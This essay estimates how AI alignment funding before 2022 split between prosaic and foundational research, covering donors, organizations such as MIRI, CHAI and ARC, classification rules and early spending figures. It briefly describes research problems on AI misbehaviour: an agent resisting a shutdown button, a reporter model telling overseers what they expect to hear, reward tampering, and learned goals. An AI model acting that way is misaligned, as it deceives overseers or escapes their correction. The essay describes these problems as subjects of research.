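# Estimating the Split Between Prosaic and Foundational Alignment Funding Before 2022

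## The two kinds of alignment research and who paid for them

AI alignment is research on how to make advanced AI systems pursue the goals people intend. The field was small before 2022, and most of its money came from a few donors, of which the foundation Open Philanthropy was by far the largest. They funded two kinds of work. Some researchers assumed that advanced AI would look much like existing machine learning, and they looked for ways to align systems of that sort. Others thought that nobody could safely align an advanced AI without a basic theory of agents, reasoning and goals. The split in funding between the two may give some indication of when the donors expected advanced AI to arrive.

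The word "aligned" has a broad and a narrow sense. *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) applies it to a smarter-than-human system that reliably pursues beneficial goals. In 2018 Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, proposed a narrower definition, under which an AI is aligned with its operator if it is trying to do what the operator wants. By his definition an aligned system can still make mistakes, and working out what people ought to want is a separate problem. The broad sense is more convenient for counting grants because Soares and Fallenstein list moral uncertainty as one of their problems, and the narrow sense would exclude it.

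### Prosaic alignment

Christiano also introduced the word "prosaic". In a November 2016 essay, written while he was still a doctoral student at Berkeley, he asked what would happen if people built AI that could match human behaviour without any fundamentally new idea about how intelligence works. Such an AI would probably come from reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error to collect a numerical reward. Programmers could already write code that might become superhuman with enough computing power and tuning, but nobody could write code that would align the result. Prosaic alignment is research on aligning advanced AI built with roughly the methods already known.

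Christiano argued for starting work on prosaic AI alignment at once. Engineers still had a good deal to learn about architectures and optimization before they could build prosaic AI, but he thought little of it would help turn a vague alignment proposal into a usable one. He put the chance of prosaic AI at more than 10 percent, without claiming it was the likely outcome, and expected much of the work to carry over to whatever people built instead. He also thought prosaic AI was more probable if advanced AI came soon, which is one reason people came to see the work as a bet on shorter timelines.

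*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) sets out five practical problems. One of them, avoiding side effects, is an example of this kind of question. Suppose engineers reward a warehouse robot for each box it puts on a shelf. Breaking a lamp on the way does not lower the reward, because the reward does not take lamps into account. The engineers need a way to get the robot to leave the rest of the building alone without listing every object in advance. They can test solutions on existing systems, and they will usually find out if one fails.

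### Foundational alignment

Foundational alignment is research that seeks a basic theory of agents, reasoning and goals before, or independently of, any particular method of building AI. Its main early form was the agent foundations agenda of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley where Soares and Fallenstein worked. (An agenda, here, is a connected programme of research questions.)

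Soares and Fallenstein started from the idea that tests alone cannot justify trust in a system smarter than its testers. Justified trust requires a precise statement of the problem the system is meant to solve and an understanding of why the system solves it. Engineers cannot understand why a system works until they have a design, but stating the problem precisely is theoretical work that can be done with pencil and paper.

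MIRI explained its research by analogy with chess. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that no machine could play the game, since no move follows by necessity from the position on the board. In 1950 Claude Shannon described an ideal player that searches the whole tree of possible moves and works backwards from the end. No computer can search that tree, but a programmer who understands the idea can say what a practical shortcut is meant to approximate, which Poe could not have done. MIRI wanted to do for general intelligence what Shannon did for chess, whether smarter-than-human systems were ten years away or a hundred.

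One of the agenda's questions is called naturalized induction. In the 1960s Ray Solomonoff described an ideal predictor that receives a stream of bits from an unknown environment and must predict the next one. It treats every computer program that could have produced the stream as a hypothesis, gives simpler hypotheses more weight, and discards those that the data contradict. The predictor is assumed to stand outside the environment, but a real AI runs on hardware inside the world it is trying to predict, so it should consider only worlds that contain the AI itself. Researchers can't determine which worlds those are, what "simpler" means among them, or how to score the AI's predictions by training a model and looking at the result.

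Soares and Fallenstein admitted that some of their topics, such as decision theory, could look like general AI theory with no special bearing on alignment. They argued that a theory of reliable decision-making would give designers a standard for judging practical methods, even if the theory was too idealized to run.

Some people at MIRI went further and thought that aligning prosaic AI was probably infeasible. Christiano answered that this is very hard to establish, because it means ruling out every method anyone might think of. He added that if it were true, the world would need to know early, because it could not hope to catch up on alignment after building the AI. This is a good argument for doing some prosaic research even if MIRI was right, but it doesn't settle how a donor should have divided a budget.

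MIRI also worked on both sides of the division, so funding for MIRI can't automatically be counted as foundational. It retitled its existing agenda "Agent Foundations" only in July 2016, to distinguish it from a new machine learning agenda that it planned to pursue in parallel, according to an update to *Our new technical research agenda overview* (2014).

### The payers

Open Philanthropy, which renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025, drew most of its money from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. It made AI safety a focus area in 2016, according to Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of AI safety*. *A Genealogy of AI Safety*, a dataset of events and grants that runs to June 2026, shows its annual giving to technical safety rising from $1.19 million in 2015 to $81.7 million in 2021.

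The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit founded in 2014, received $10 million from Elon Musk in 2015 and used it for a programme of research grants. Open Philanthropy also gave to the institute. Passing on donated money in this way is called regranting, and it means one dollar can appear in two donors' records.

Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, gave mostly through intermediaries. The Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative distributed part of his money until 2019, when the Survival and Flourishing Fund took over. Timelines Wiki puts his grants for 2021 at $15–20 million, much of it for AI safety.

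The Long-Term Future Fund opened in 2017 to pool donations and make small grants, many of them to individuals. *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation*, a survey of grant databases last updated in January 2025, lists the fund's median AI safety grant as about $25,000, compared with $257,000 for Open Philanthropy. About half of the fund's money came from Open Philanthropy, so regranting is a problem here too.

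Individual donors mattered most to MIRI. Blake Borgeson gave it $300,000 in 2016, and several people who had grown rich on cryptocurrency gave in 2017. The largest gifts came in 2021, when an anonymous cryptocurrency holder gave $15.6 million and Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum, gave $4 million.

DeepMind, OpenAI and, from 2021, Anthropic paid their own safety researchers. Grant databases don't record these salaries. The survey of grant databases estimates this spending by multiplying team size by salary and doubling the result to cover overheads, which gives about $32 million a year, with a range of $19–54 million. That total includes Conjecture, which was founded in 2022, so the figure doesn't apply to earlier years, though the same method could be used for them.

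### The recipients

MIRI, founded in 2000 as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, is the obvious candidate for foundational money. The Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) opened at Berkeley in 2016 under the computer scientist Stuart Russell, with about $5.6 million from Open Philanthropy. The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), which the philosopher Nick Bostrom ran at Oxford from 2005 until it closed in 2024, did mostly broad work on risks to humanity, but some of its research was close to MIRI's. Stuart Armstrong, who worked at FHI, found a partial answer to a problem on MIRI's agenda. The problem was how to design an agent that shuts down when someone presses a button, but has no reason to press the button itself or to keep others away from it.

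OpenAI started in 2015 as a non-profit and did alignment research alongside its main business of building capable systems. Ought, which launched in 2018, studied how to break hard questions into smaller ones that people or machine learning systems could answer. Redwood Research experimented on existing language models and grew quickly in 2021, when it received $9.4 million from Open Philanthropy. Christiano, who had previously run the language model alignment team at OpenAI, founded the Alignment Research Center (ARC) the same year. Filan (2021), who interviewed him for a podcast, described his work at ARC as developing ways to align future machine learning systems.

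### The quantity to estimate

The split comes down to one fraction:

**foundational share = foundational dollars / (foundational dollars + prosaic dollars)**

The denominator includes only technical alignment research. In 2019 Open Philanthropy committed $55 million over five years to the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a policy institute at Georgetown. If the denominator included all AI grants, this commitment would make foundational research look negligible that year, whatever happened in technical funding.

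Few grants fall wholly on one side, so anyone estimating the split has to divide them. For a grant of *a* dollars, let *f* be the fraction that paid for foundational work and *p* the fraction that paid for prosaic work. The grant adds *fa* to the formula's numerator and (*f* + *p*)*a* to its denominator. The two fractions may add up to less than one, since a grant may also have paid for offices, conferences or research unrelated to alignment.

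Two Open Philanthropy grants from 2017, $3.75 million to MIRI and $30 million to OpenAI, show how much these judgements affect the estimate. The OpenAI grant was general support, which the recipient may spend on any of its work. The table gives the share for these two grants alone under several readings. The percentages are calculated from the two amounts. The fractions are illustrative, and nobody has published them as estimates.

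| MIRI grant ($3.75 million) | OpenAI grant ($30 million) | Foundational share |
|---|---|---|
| All foundational | All prosaic | 11% |
| Half foundational, half prosaic | All prosaic | 6% |
| All foundational | One tenth prosaic, the rest not alignment | 56% |
| Half foundational, half prosaic | One tenth prosaic, the rest not alignment | 28% |

The OpenAI grant creates the most uncertainty. Anyone who counts it in full as prosaic alignment funding will conclude that Open Philanthropy hardly cared for foundational work in 2017, while anyone who thinks it mainly bought influence over a company, or paid for ordinary AI development, may conclude the opposite. MIRI's funding is also hard to divide. MIRI (2016) announced a $500,000 grant from Open Philanthropy for work on both of its agendas, but did not say how the sum would be split between them.

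The estimate also depends on whose money is counted. Open Philanthropy's database is the easiest record to use, but it omits the $19.6 million that MIRI received from two cryptocurrency donors in 2021, which lowers the foundational share. It also omits the payrolls of companies' alignment teams, which raises the foundational share because those teams worked largely on machine learning. There is no reason to expect the two omissions to cancel.

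Annual totals also depend on how grants are dated. Open Philanthropy awarded CHAI about $11 million in 2021 to cover five years. An award-year total counts the whole sum in 2021, while an annualized total counts about $2.2 million in each of the five years. The organization's actual spending may follow neither pattern. *A Genealogy of AI Safety* puts MIRI's budget at about $7.5 million a year, so the two gifts of 2021 would have lasted more than two and a half years at that rate. Awards are better evidence of what donors wanted at the time, and spending is better evidence of how much research took place. A series that switches between them will show jumps caused only by the change in measure.

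Nobody appears to have published yearly figures on how alignment funding before 2022 was split between prosaic and foundational work. *A Genealogy of AI Safety* probably comes nearest. It sorts 79 grants worth $763.6 million into research tracks, including agent foundations. It has no single prosaic track, so a reader would have to combine interpretability, scalable oversight and several others, then remove everything after 2021. Its individual grants from Open Philanthropy add up to $176.8 million, but its annual totals for the same donor come to $304.5 million, so adding up the tracks would miss a large part of the main funder's giving. It also describes agent foundations as losing its appeal to donors around 2020, but its appendix classes such causal explanations as interpretation of the recorded events.

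Other attempts are partial. *Brief analysis of OP Technical AI Safety Funding* sorts Open Philanthropy's grants into clusters that include "Empirical" and "Theory". Sebastian Farquhar estimated spending across the field for 2014 to 2017, and the pseudonymous writer Larks collected the budgets of individual organizations in annual charity reviews. *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation* adds up grants by donor but does not separate them by agenda.

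## Where the line between prosaic and foundational work falls

Estimating the foundational share from grant records requires labelling the research first, and the result depends on how a handful of organizations are labelled. Redwood Research, which experimented on existing language models, and MIRI before 2016 are easy to classify. MIRI's later programmes, CHAI, ARC, Ought and FHI are harder. People disagree about them partly because "foundational" can mean that the research is theoretical, that it does not depend on current machine learning, or that it will take a long time to pay off.

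### Method, dependence and payoff

Alignment research is prosaic if it assumes that advanced AI will resemble existing machine learning, and foundational if it does not. Either kind of research can involve no experiments or consist mostly of writing code.

ARC accepted the prosaic premise and did theoretical work, mainly on eliciting latent knowledge. *(My understanding of) What Everyone in Technical Alignment is Doing and Why* (Larsen and Lifland, 2022) explains this problem with two models. Engineers train a "predictor" to forecast the state of the world and act on its forecasts. They then train a "reporter" to answer questions using the predictor's internal information. Because the training questions are ones people have already answered, the reporter can score just as well by learning to predict what a person would think. If a thief steals a diamond and puts a photograph of it in front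 of the security camera, the predictor may register that the diamond is gone, but a reporter that learned to predict human judgments will answer that it is still there.

ARC's research was prosaic, even though ARC looked for a solution mainly by argument and counterexample, and Larsen and Lifland class it with MIRI as "mostly conceptual". The problem exists only because the predictor is a trained model, whose beliefs nobody wrote down or can simply read off.

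MIRI did the reverse from 2017. Nate Soares's *2018 Update* (2018) describes researchers building software to test their intuitions, much of it in Haskell. They wanted "entirely new low-level foundations for optimization" as an alternative to gradient descent, the procedure used to fit most current machine learning systems to data. Their method was partly experimental, but they hoped to do without existing machine learning.

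Sorting grants into theory and experiment, as *Brief analysis of OP Technical AI Safety Funding* does, therefore doesn't give the foundational share. It would move ARC into the theory group with MIRI and, taken literally, could count MIRI's largest programme as experiment.

The time until payoff is also a separate question. In *Using Machine Learning to Address AI Risk* (2016), Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues at MIRI listed two assumptions behind a new agenda: future AI might be substantially similar to present-day machine learning, and it might come soon. Someone could hold either assumption without the other, for example by expecting deep learning to reach human level in forty years, or a wholly new method to get there in ten. Soares thought speed was essential while he was looking for a replacement for gradient descent, and ARC's problem arises once trained models are capable enough,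 whenever that happens.

### MIRI's programmes

Until the spring of 2016, MIRI's research was foundational by any definition. Soares and Fallenstein had chosen problems that would arise in almost any sufficiently advanced AI system, however it was built.

In May 2016 MIRI announced a second agenda, later called "Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems". Jessica Taylor, Patrick LaVictoire and Andrew Critch, half of the team, planned to spend most of their time on it for at least a year. They asked what would follow if techniques similar to the machine learning of the time produced artificial general intelligence (AGI), and they started with eight problems. One was how a classifier can detect that its training data are ambiguous. If every picture of a tank shows a cloudy day and every picture without a tank shows a sunny one, the classifier should refer a picture of a tank in sunshine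 to a person. Another was how a system can produce new examples of a concept without producing strange ones. A system trained on a hundred burritos should not make a tiny one just because tiny burritos are cheap.

This agenda belongs on the prosaic side, along with about half of MIRI's research spending while the agenda lasted. It started from the assumption that defines prosaic alignment, and its problem of low-impact agents is close to the problem of avoiding side effects in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. There is also a case for calling it foundational. Taylor expected much of the work to improve the theory of AI systems that carry out limited tasks, and MIRI's *2017 Updates and Strategy* (2017) puts most of it under "error tolerance" and "value specification", two headings from the older agenda.

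It did not last long. Taylor and LaVictoire had left by July 2017, according to the Future of Life Institute's copy of *MIRI's July 2017 Newsletter* (2017). MIRI's *2017 in Review* (2018) reports that MIRI worked less on the agenda that year because it had proved less obviously tractable than the others. MIRI budgeted $1.75 million for 2016 and spent just under $2.1 million in 2017. Half of a year's spending is therefore about $1 million, which is roughly the most that could move between the prosaic and foundational totals depending on how the agenda is labeled.

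The dates matter more when deciding how to split a grant. Open Philanthropy made its 2016 grant for both agendas while the team was dividing its time between them, so a half-and-half split is reasonable. It made a much larger grant for general support in October 2017, according to its *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2017)*. By then, two of the three people who had started the machine learning agenda had left, so a half-and-half split of that grant is hard to defend.

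Far more money depends on how we classify the research that MIRI began in 2017. MIRI reported spending a total of about $19 million from 2017 to 2020, and this research was its largest focus. It did not publish the technical details, in part because it feared that some results might help others build AGI sooner.

The software is the main reason somemight call this work prosaic. Early in 2017, MIRI was looking for engineers to prototype and test safety ideas related to machine learning. By the end of 2018, it was recruiting from a wide pool of engineers and hiring much more slowly for agent foundations, as MIRI (2018) told its donors. Anyone who judged MIRI by its job advertisements would have concluded that it had switched to machine learning.

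Soares instead saw the work as the same sort of problem MIRI had always attacked, approached from new angles. He thought readers who were not excited by logical inductors, MIRI's formal model of how to assign probabilities to unproved mathematical statements, would probably not be excited by the new research either. He contrasted it with efforts to make current systems more robust, because he believed that an AGI built on similar principles would still be too opaque to align. MIRI's *2018 in Review* (2019) likewise gives the old and new programmes a common aim, "deconfusion", which means becoming able to think about a topic without constantly talking nonsense.

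Foundational is the better label for MIRI's largest programme, because the researchers sought a basic understanding of optimization and reasoning and deliberately avoided relying on existing methods. Almost all the evidence for this comes from MIRI, though, and outsiders could not inspect the research. A strict reader could object that a replacement for gradient descent is itself a particular method of building AI, so the programme was neither prosaic nor foundational. That is a fair reading of the definitions, but it would leave the programme out of the count.

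In December 2020 Soares reported that the project had "largely failed". Neither he nor Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, had enough hope in it to keep it as their main work. In MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020) Soares wrote that he did not know whether to blame the execution, the difficulty of the subject or the underlying theory, but that progress had been too slow given how soon AGI might arrive. Some staff left, some tried to rescue the research and others turned to new experiments. MIRI's *December 2020 Newsletter* (2020) calls this "scaling back".

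Work on agent foundations continued after the announcement. In the same year, Scott Garrabrant published Cartesian frames, a model of agency that doesn't take the boundary between an agent and its environment as given. Vanessa Kosoy was developing infra-Bayesianism, a theory of reasoning for cases where all of the reasoner's hypotheses may be false. MIRI later said that in 2021 and 2022 it searched for more promising plans and gave smaller-scale support to both agent foundations and the 2017 research. Some of its 2021 spending therefore went to no settled agenda. There is little reason to call that part prosaic, since MIRI's leaders remained pessimistic about most of the proposals popular elsewhere.

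MIRI employed at least one clearly prosaic researcher. Evan Hubinger joined in 2019 and worked on amplification, Christiano's proposal for building up a trustworthy AI by having people and AI systems answer hard questions together. In 2020 he published a comparison of eleven proposals for building safe advanced AI, which he described as the leading prosaic ones.

### CHAI, ARC, Ought and FHI

CHAI is harder to place than any of MIRI's programmes. Much of its research concerned inverse reinforcement learning, in which a system watches someone's behaviour and infers what reward would explain it, rather than learning to collect a reward it is given. Stuart Russell built his approach to alignment on a version of this called an assistance game, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning. In this game, a human and a robot both try to maximize the human's reward, but only the human knows what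 it is.

A small example with invented numbers shows why this might keep a robot under control. The robot is considering an action that it thinks is equally likely to be worth 10 or −8 to the human. If it acts, the expected value is (10 − 8)/2 = 1. If it announces the action and lets the human switch it off, the value is 10 when the action is good and 0 when it is bad, for an expected value of 5. The robot does better by not disabling the switch, provided the human knows when to press it.

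Neural networks do not appear in the argument, which is a good reason to call the theory foundational. Lifland understood that Russell and others mainly expected the approach to help if deep learning did not scale to AGI. Larsen thought deep learning would scale, and objected that the hard part is getting a deep learning system to try to maximize the human's reward. But the approach's concepts come from reinforcement learning, and many of CHAI's researchers worked on current systems. In one project, they measured how far trained neural networks divide into separate modules. Larsen and Lifland classify CHAI as "mixed".

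It seems best to split CHAI's work by project. The general theory of assistance games leans foundational, while experiments on trained networks and algorithms that learn rewards from data are prosaic. Some papers contain both, and reasonable people will divide them differently. How CHAI's work is classified matters a great deal for 2016, when Open Philanthropy gave CHAI about eleven times as much as it gave MIRI.

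Whether ARC is labeled prosaic or foundational has little effect on funding totals before 2022, because the organization started in 2021 and had three researchers a year later. The label matters more as a test of whether a classification follows the definitions or just separates people who write proofs from people who run code.

Ought's work changed over time. Its early experiments split hard questions into parts small enough for a person to answer without seeing the rest. This early work was prosaic in purpose, although it didn't require a machine learning system and could be seen as basic research on reasoning. Ought wanted to know whether machine learning systems could eventually answer the parts, and whether people could then trust the combined answer.

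Later Ought built Elicit, a research assistant that runs on language models. Larsen and Lifland explain that Ought wanted AI developers to supervise the steps of a system's reasoning instead of only its final results. Elicit was certainly not foundational, but it is less clear that all of it was alignment research, since Ought offered it to researchers in every field. Lifland, who had worked at Ought, was unsure whether speeding up science in general was good. A cautious estimate would count the early experiments as prosaic and leave part of the later product work out of the total for alignment funding.

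The main difficulty with FHI is deciding how much of its work to count. Even within AI, much of it dealt with strategy or policy, which the denominator excludes. Larsen and Lifland thought that FHI's main technical group in 2022, which it shared with DeepMind, had about three of the institute's perhaps twenty people. That would put about 15 percent of FHI's staff in scope, but the group only formed in 2021, so the figure is weak evidence about earlier years.

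The technical work was also a mix of prosaic and foundational research. The group used diagrams of cause and effect to work out when an agent has an incentive to tamper with its own reward. The diagrams apply to many kinds of agents, but the group applied them to reinforcement learning. Stuart Armstrong, who had earlier worked on MIRI's shutdown problem, wrote in 2020 about what happens when an AI system encounters situations unlike its training data, which is a machine learning problem. He was also a MIRI research associate, and MIRI included his papers in its 2020 review, so someone who measured effort by publications could easily credit the same research to both institutions.

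### Rules for mixed organizations

The quickest rule is to label each organization as a whole. It gives consistent answers that anyone can check, which is useful when a list of grants names only recipients. It works for Redwood, but it misclassifies about half of MIRI's research in late 2016 and includes a great deal of nontechnical work from FHI.

Labelling each project follows the definitions more closely, but it requires knowing what the projects were and what they cost. MIRI kept most of its research private after 2017, and even its public work does not always fit clearly into one category. *Risks from Learned Optimization*, which Hubinger wrote with Garrabrant and others, is about machine learning systems that develop their own goals during training. MIRI (2019) reported that the paper then informed Garrabrant's work on agent foundations.

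Staff time is a good substitute for spending data where an organization says who worked on what. MIRI did so in 2016, and salaries made up the vast majority of its expenses, so the split in its staff was close to the split in its spending. It published no similar breakdown for the years after 2017. Using staff counts also means assuming that a senior researcher and a new engineer cost the same, and that office and recruitment costs divide in the same proportion as the researchers.

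The remaining option is to add a "mixed" class. This spares the person making the estimate from inventing fractions, but it does not produce a single share. If *F* is the clearly foundational money, *P* the clearly prosaic money and *M* the mixed money, the share lies between

***F* / (*F* + *P* + *M*) and (*F* + *M*) / (*F* + *P* + *M*).**

If $5 million is foundational, $20 million prosaic and $10 million mixed, the foundational share is between 14 and 43 percent, depending on how the mixed funding is counted. As the mixed class grows, this range soon becomes too wide to be useful, so the class should include only work that the other rules cannot classify.

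MIRI's 2020 budget shows how much the choice matters. MIRI expected to spend just over $7.4 million that year, with a research team of about twenty. Suppose that everyone else spent $30 million on technical alignment research, all of it prosaic. The $30 million figure is invented, and the calculations in the table below were done for this example.

| Reading of MIRI's budget | Foundational | Prosaic | Left out | Share of the field |
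|---|---|---|---|---|
| All foundational | $7.4 million | $0 | $0 | 20% |
| One researcher in twenty prosaic | $7.0 million | $0.4 million | $0 | 19% |
| Half foundational, half prosaic | $3.7 million | $3.7 million | $0 | 10% |
| Agent foundations only, an unknown part | $0–3.7 million | $0 | $3.7–7.4 million | 0–11% |

The second row treats Hubinger as the only prosaic researcher, which is a guess because the team's work was mostly private. Still, it suggests that a few exceptions at MIRI would hardly matter. The half-and-half reading applies the 2016 arrangement to 2020, when it no longer held, and nothing MIRI published about 2020 supports that reading.

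In the last row, the estimator leaves the 2017 research unlabelled. That programme was MIRI's largest, so agent foundations took at most half of the budget and possibly much less. If the 2017 research was foundational, as argued above, the top two rows are the most plausible. Someone who rejects that argument could use the same accounts and get half the share or almost none of it.

### Agreement between coders

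Whether such labels depend on the person applying them is something one can test. Two people, usually called coders, receive the same written definitions and the same list of grants. They label every grant without consulting each other, and then compare. Simple agreement is a poor measure, because two coders who call nearly everything prosaic will agree most of the time by luck. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

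**κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)**

Here *p*ₒ is the proportion of grants on which the coders agreed, and *p*ₑ is the proportion on which they would have agreed by chance, given how often each coder used each label. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

Suppose there are 50 grants. Both coders call 35 of them prosaic and 5 foundational, and they disagree about the other 10, with each coder calling five of those foundational. They agree on 40 of the 50 grants, so *p*ₒ is 0.80. Each coder used "prosaic" for 80 percent of the grants and "foundational" for 20 percent, so *p*ₑ is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. Kappa is 0.12/0.32, or about 0.38, which is rather weak agreement even though the coders gave the same label to 80 percent of the grants. They agreed on only five of the 15 grants that at least one of them called foundational.

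The coders should also measure their disagreement in dollars, because they could agree on forty small grants to individuals and still get very different estimates if they disagreed about CHAI. The simplest way to report this is to compute the foundational share separately from each coder's labels and publish both figures. If the coders assign fractions instead of labels, the average difference between their fractions, weighted by grant size, gives a similar measure of disagreement.

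Two coders could agree on most labels and still be wrong. If both took "foundational" to mean "theoretical", they would both misclassify ARC. Neither could see MIRI's unpublished research, so their agreement about it would show only that they had read the same announcements.

It is unclear whether anyone has run this test on alignment grants. Larsen and Lifland often gave separate opinions of an organization's work, but they charted their shared impression of where each organization stood between conceptual and applied research. They expected to get some things wrong and revised several descriptions after researchers at the organizations wrote to them. In *Shallow review of live agendas in alignment & safety* (2023), Gavin Leech and a co-author assigned each piece of work to one cluster but warned that the clusters overlap substantially.

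They also used "prosaic alignment" more narrowly, for methods that nudge a model by optimizing its output, and put interpretability and several other kinds of research on current models under separate headings. A coder who used that definition would count much less research as prosaic than one who used Christiano's, so the definitions have to be written down before labeling begins.

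## Early estimates of spending across the field, 2014 to 2017

Even if coders agreed on every label, they would still need to know what each group spent. The best figures for the field's early years are probably in Sebastian Farquhar's *Changes in funding in the AI safety field* (2017). Farquhar tried to count money when people did the work, not when a donor announced a grant, so his totals measure spending. He estimated $1.75 million for 2014, $3.28 million for 2015 and $6.56 million for 2016, and forecast $10.5 million for 2017.

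He also broke the totals down by field of work, in millions of dollars:

| | 2014 | 2015 | 2016 | 2017 (forecast) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical research at universities | 0 | 0 | 1.22 | 1.48 |
| Technical research at companies | 0 | 0.70 | 1.60 | 2.10 |
| Technical research at non-profits | 0.95 | 1.65 | 1.84 | 2.08 |
| Strategy | 0.80 | 0.93 | 1.50 | 2.14 |
| Ethics | 0 | 0 | 0.19 | 0.16 |
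| Outreach | 0 | 0 | 0.17 | 1.10 |
| Rationality training | 0 | 0 | 0.04 | not given |
| Total | 1.75 | 3.28 | 6.56 | 9.09 |

The 2017 total here is lower than in Farquhar's headline forecast, mainly because he left rationality training blank in the table but assumed $1 million for it in his chart. About $0.4 million of the difference remains unexplained. The figures also seem rough elsewhere, since Farquhar wrote that strategy budgets grew by about 20 percent in 2016, but the table shows 61 percent.

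Farquhar divided technical work by type of employer, so none of these categories separates prosaic from foundational research. He was aware of the difference, though, and remarked that MIRI's agenda placed little emphasis on deep learning and was still the largest coherent research project in the field. He also wanted more academics to lead work on the *Concrete Problems* agenda for the sake of diversity. His breakdown nevertheless helps in estimating the split because, according to him, MIRI was the only non-profit doing technical research in 2016.

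### Which research he counted

Farquhar included organizations that explicitly worked to reduce existential risk from superintelligent machines. Some described themselves that way, and people in the field pointed him to others. If an organization worked on AI safety only part of the time, he estimated the proportion from its list of projects. He left out near-term AI policy, as well as research on topics such as verification and transparency that was done for other reasons.

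This rule probably raises the foundational share, since much of the excluded research was about existing systems. *The academic contribution to AI safety seems large*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that estimates like Farquhar's make the field look much smaller than it is. It proposes a formula for the fraction of academic AI research that helps with the alignment of advanced AI:

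**relevant fraction = (*C* × *CS* × *SL*) + (*S* × *SL*)**

*C* is the fraction of AI research that aims to make systems more capable, and *S* is the fraction that aims to make current systems safe. *CS* is the part of capabilities research that also helps make current systems safe, and *SL* is the part of current safety research that also helps with advanced AI.

Suppose, using invented values, that *C* is 95 percent, *S* is 5 percent, *CS* is 5 percent and *SL* is 10 percent. The relevant fraction is just under 1 percent. The essay estimates that 84,000 to 103,000 academics work on AI, so with 90,000 of them the formula gives nearly 900 people. It then treats their work as 80 percent less effective than explicit alignment research, which leaves the equivalent of about 175 researchers. That is more than the 94 people who, by the essay's count, had posted on the Alignment Forum, a site for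 alignment researchers, since late 2018. But the result is proportional to *SL*, and the essay's value for *SL* is a guess. If *SL* is 1 percent, the result falls to the equivalent of about 18 researchers.

One reader replied that alignment probably needs people focused on it, and guessed that explicit safety work supplied about 70 percent of the value. Dollar estimates are just as uncertain. Stephen McAleese's *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation* estimates that academic funders outside the usual safety donors contributed about $1 million a year, but its model gave a range from $220,000 to $64 million.

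Farquhar's narrow rule is better than the broad one for estimating the split, because a public agency that funded transparency work for other reasons was not betting on how people would build advanced AI. The broad rule also wouldn't add only prosaic money, since the essay's examples of relevant academic work include Gödel machines, theoretical programs that rewrite themselves only after proving that the change is an improvement.

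### Budgets, payrolls and grants

Farquhar used budgets to estimate spending by non-profits. MIRI had a budget of $1.75 million in 2016 (by coincidence, the same as his total for the whole field in 2014) and seven research fellows at the end of that year. He tried to avoid counting regranted money twice, but wasn't sure he had succeeded.

Companies did not publish what they spent on safety, so he estimated it from their researchers' time. He asked some of the researchers, and some people outside the companies, how much time the researchers spent on AI safety. He then multiplied the total by about $300,000 a year per full-time researcher to cover salary, overheads and computing. His estimate of $1.60 million for 2016 therefore corresponds to about 5.3 full-time researchers.

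That number looks high for the whole year. Farquhar thought DeepMind had three or four full-time safety researchers at the end of 2016, and that OpenAI and Google Brain had between 0.5 and 1.5. If he meant that range for each of them, the three companies had four to seven researchers in total in December. Most of DeepMind's had just joined. Unless he also counted people at other companies, he may have included a full year's cost for people who had worked a few weeks.

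The estimated cost per researcher may have been too low, however. McAleese's estimates for a later period range from $300,000 per employee at Conjecture to $600,000 at OpenAI and Anthropic. He doubled salaries based on the tax returns of MIRI, whose total expenses were 1.6 times its wages, and Redwood Research, where the ratio was 3.3. For someone earning $200,000, those ratios give $320,000 and $660,000, so the choice of multiplier alone can double the estimate. He also suspected that his figures were too low for companies such as OpenAI, which spend far more on computing than non-profits do. Salaries may have been lower in 2016, but $600,000 per researcher is reasonable for testing Farquhar's estimate.

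Most of the university money came from the Future of Life Institute, which had awarded its grants in 2015. Universities take months to process a grant, so Farquhar assumed that recipients spent none of the money in 2015, 37 percent in 2016, 31 percent in 2017 and 32 percent after that. He based the schedule on aggregate data and warned that it would be wrong for individual grants.

If all of the $1.22 million that universities spent on technical research in 2016 came from these grants, the original awards were worth about $3.3 million. They would account for about $1.02 million of the $1.48 million that Farquhar forecast for 2017. The remaining $0.46 million would have to come from other sources, such as the new centre grants he mentions, including CHAI's.

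He categorized the grants by reading their abstracts and the other projects by looking at their websites. He expected some mistakes but thought the large sums were in the right categories. Rereading the abstracts and labeling each grant prosaic or foundational would take little work and would resolve much of the uncertainty about the university money.

### MIRI's share

Dividing MIRI's 2016 budget by the $4.66 million in Farquhar's total that went to technical research gives an estimated foundational share of 38 percent. The simpler calculation, which divides by the full total, gives 27 percent, but that total includes strategy, ethics, outreach and rationality training, which the denominator should exclude.

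Half of MIRI's team planned to move to the machine learning agenda after May, so not all of its research that year was foundational. If half of MIRI's spending from June onwards was prosaic, about $1.24 million of its budget was foundational, and the foundational share of technical spending falls back to 27 percent. The table repeats these calculations with double the cost per company researcher, which raises company spending from $1.60 million to $3.20 million. All the shares are calculated from Farquhar's figures.

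| Calculation for 2016 | At $300,000 per researcher | At $600,000 per researcher |
|---|---|---|
| All of MIRI, as a share of all spending | 27% | 21% |
| All of MIRI, as a share of technical spending | 38% | 28% |
| MIRI without its machine learning work, as a share of technical spending | 27% | 20% |

*The academic contribution to AI safety seems large* states that about half of MIRI's research since 2016 was on the machine learning agenda. Applying that figure to all of 2016 would reduce MIRI's foundational share of technical spending to 19 percent at Farquhar's price. But the agenda did not start until the spring, and MIRI did less work on it in 2017, so half is too high for most of the period.

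These calculations also treat all the university research as prosaic. Farquhar called it very diverse, and some of it may have been foundational. If all of it was, which is very unlikely, the foundational share in the bottom row would rise from 27 to 53 percent at his price. A figure between a quarter and a third seems reasonable for 2016, or closer to a fifth or a quarter with the higher price for company researchers.

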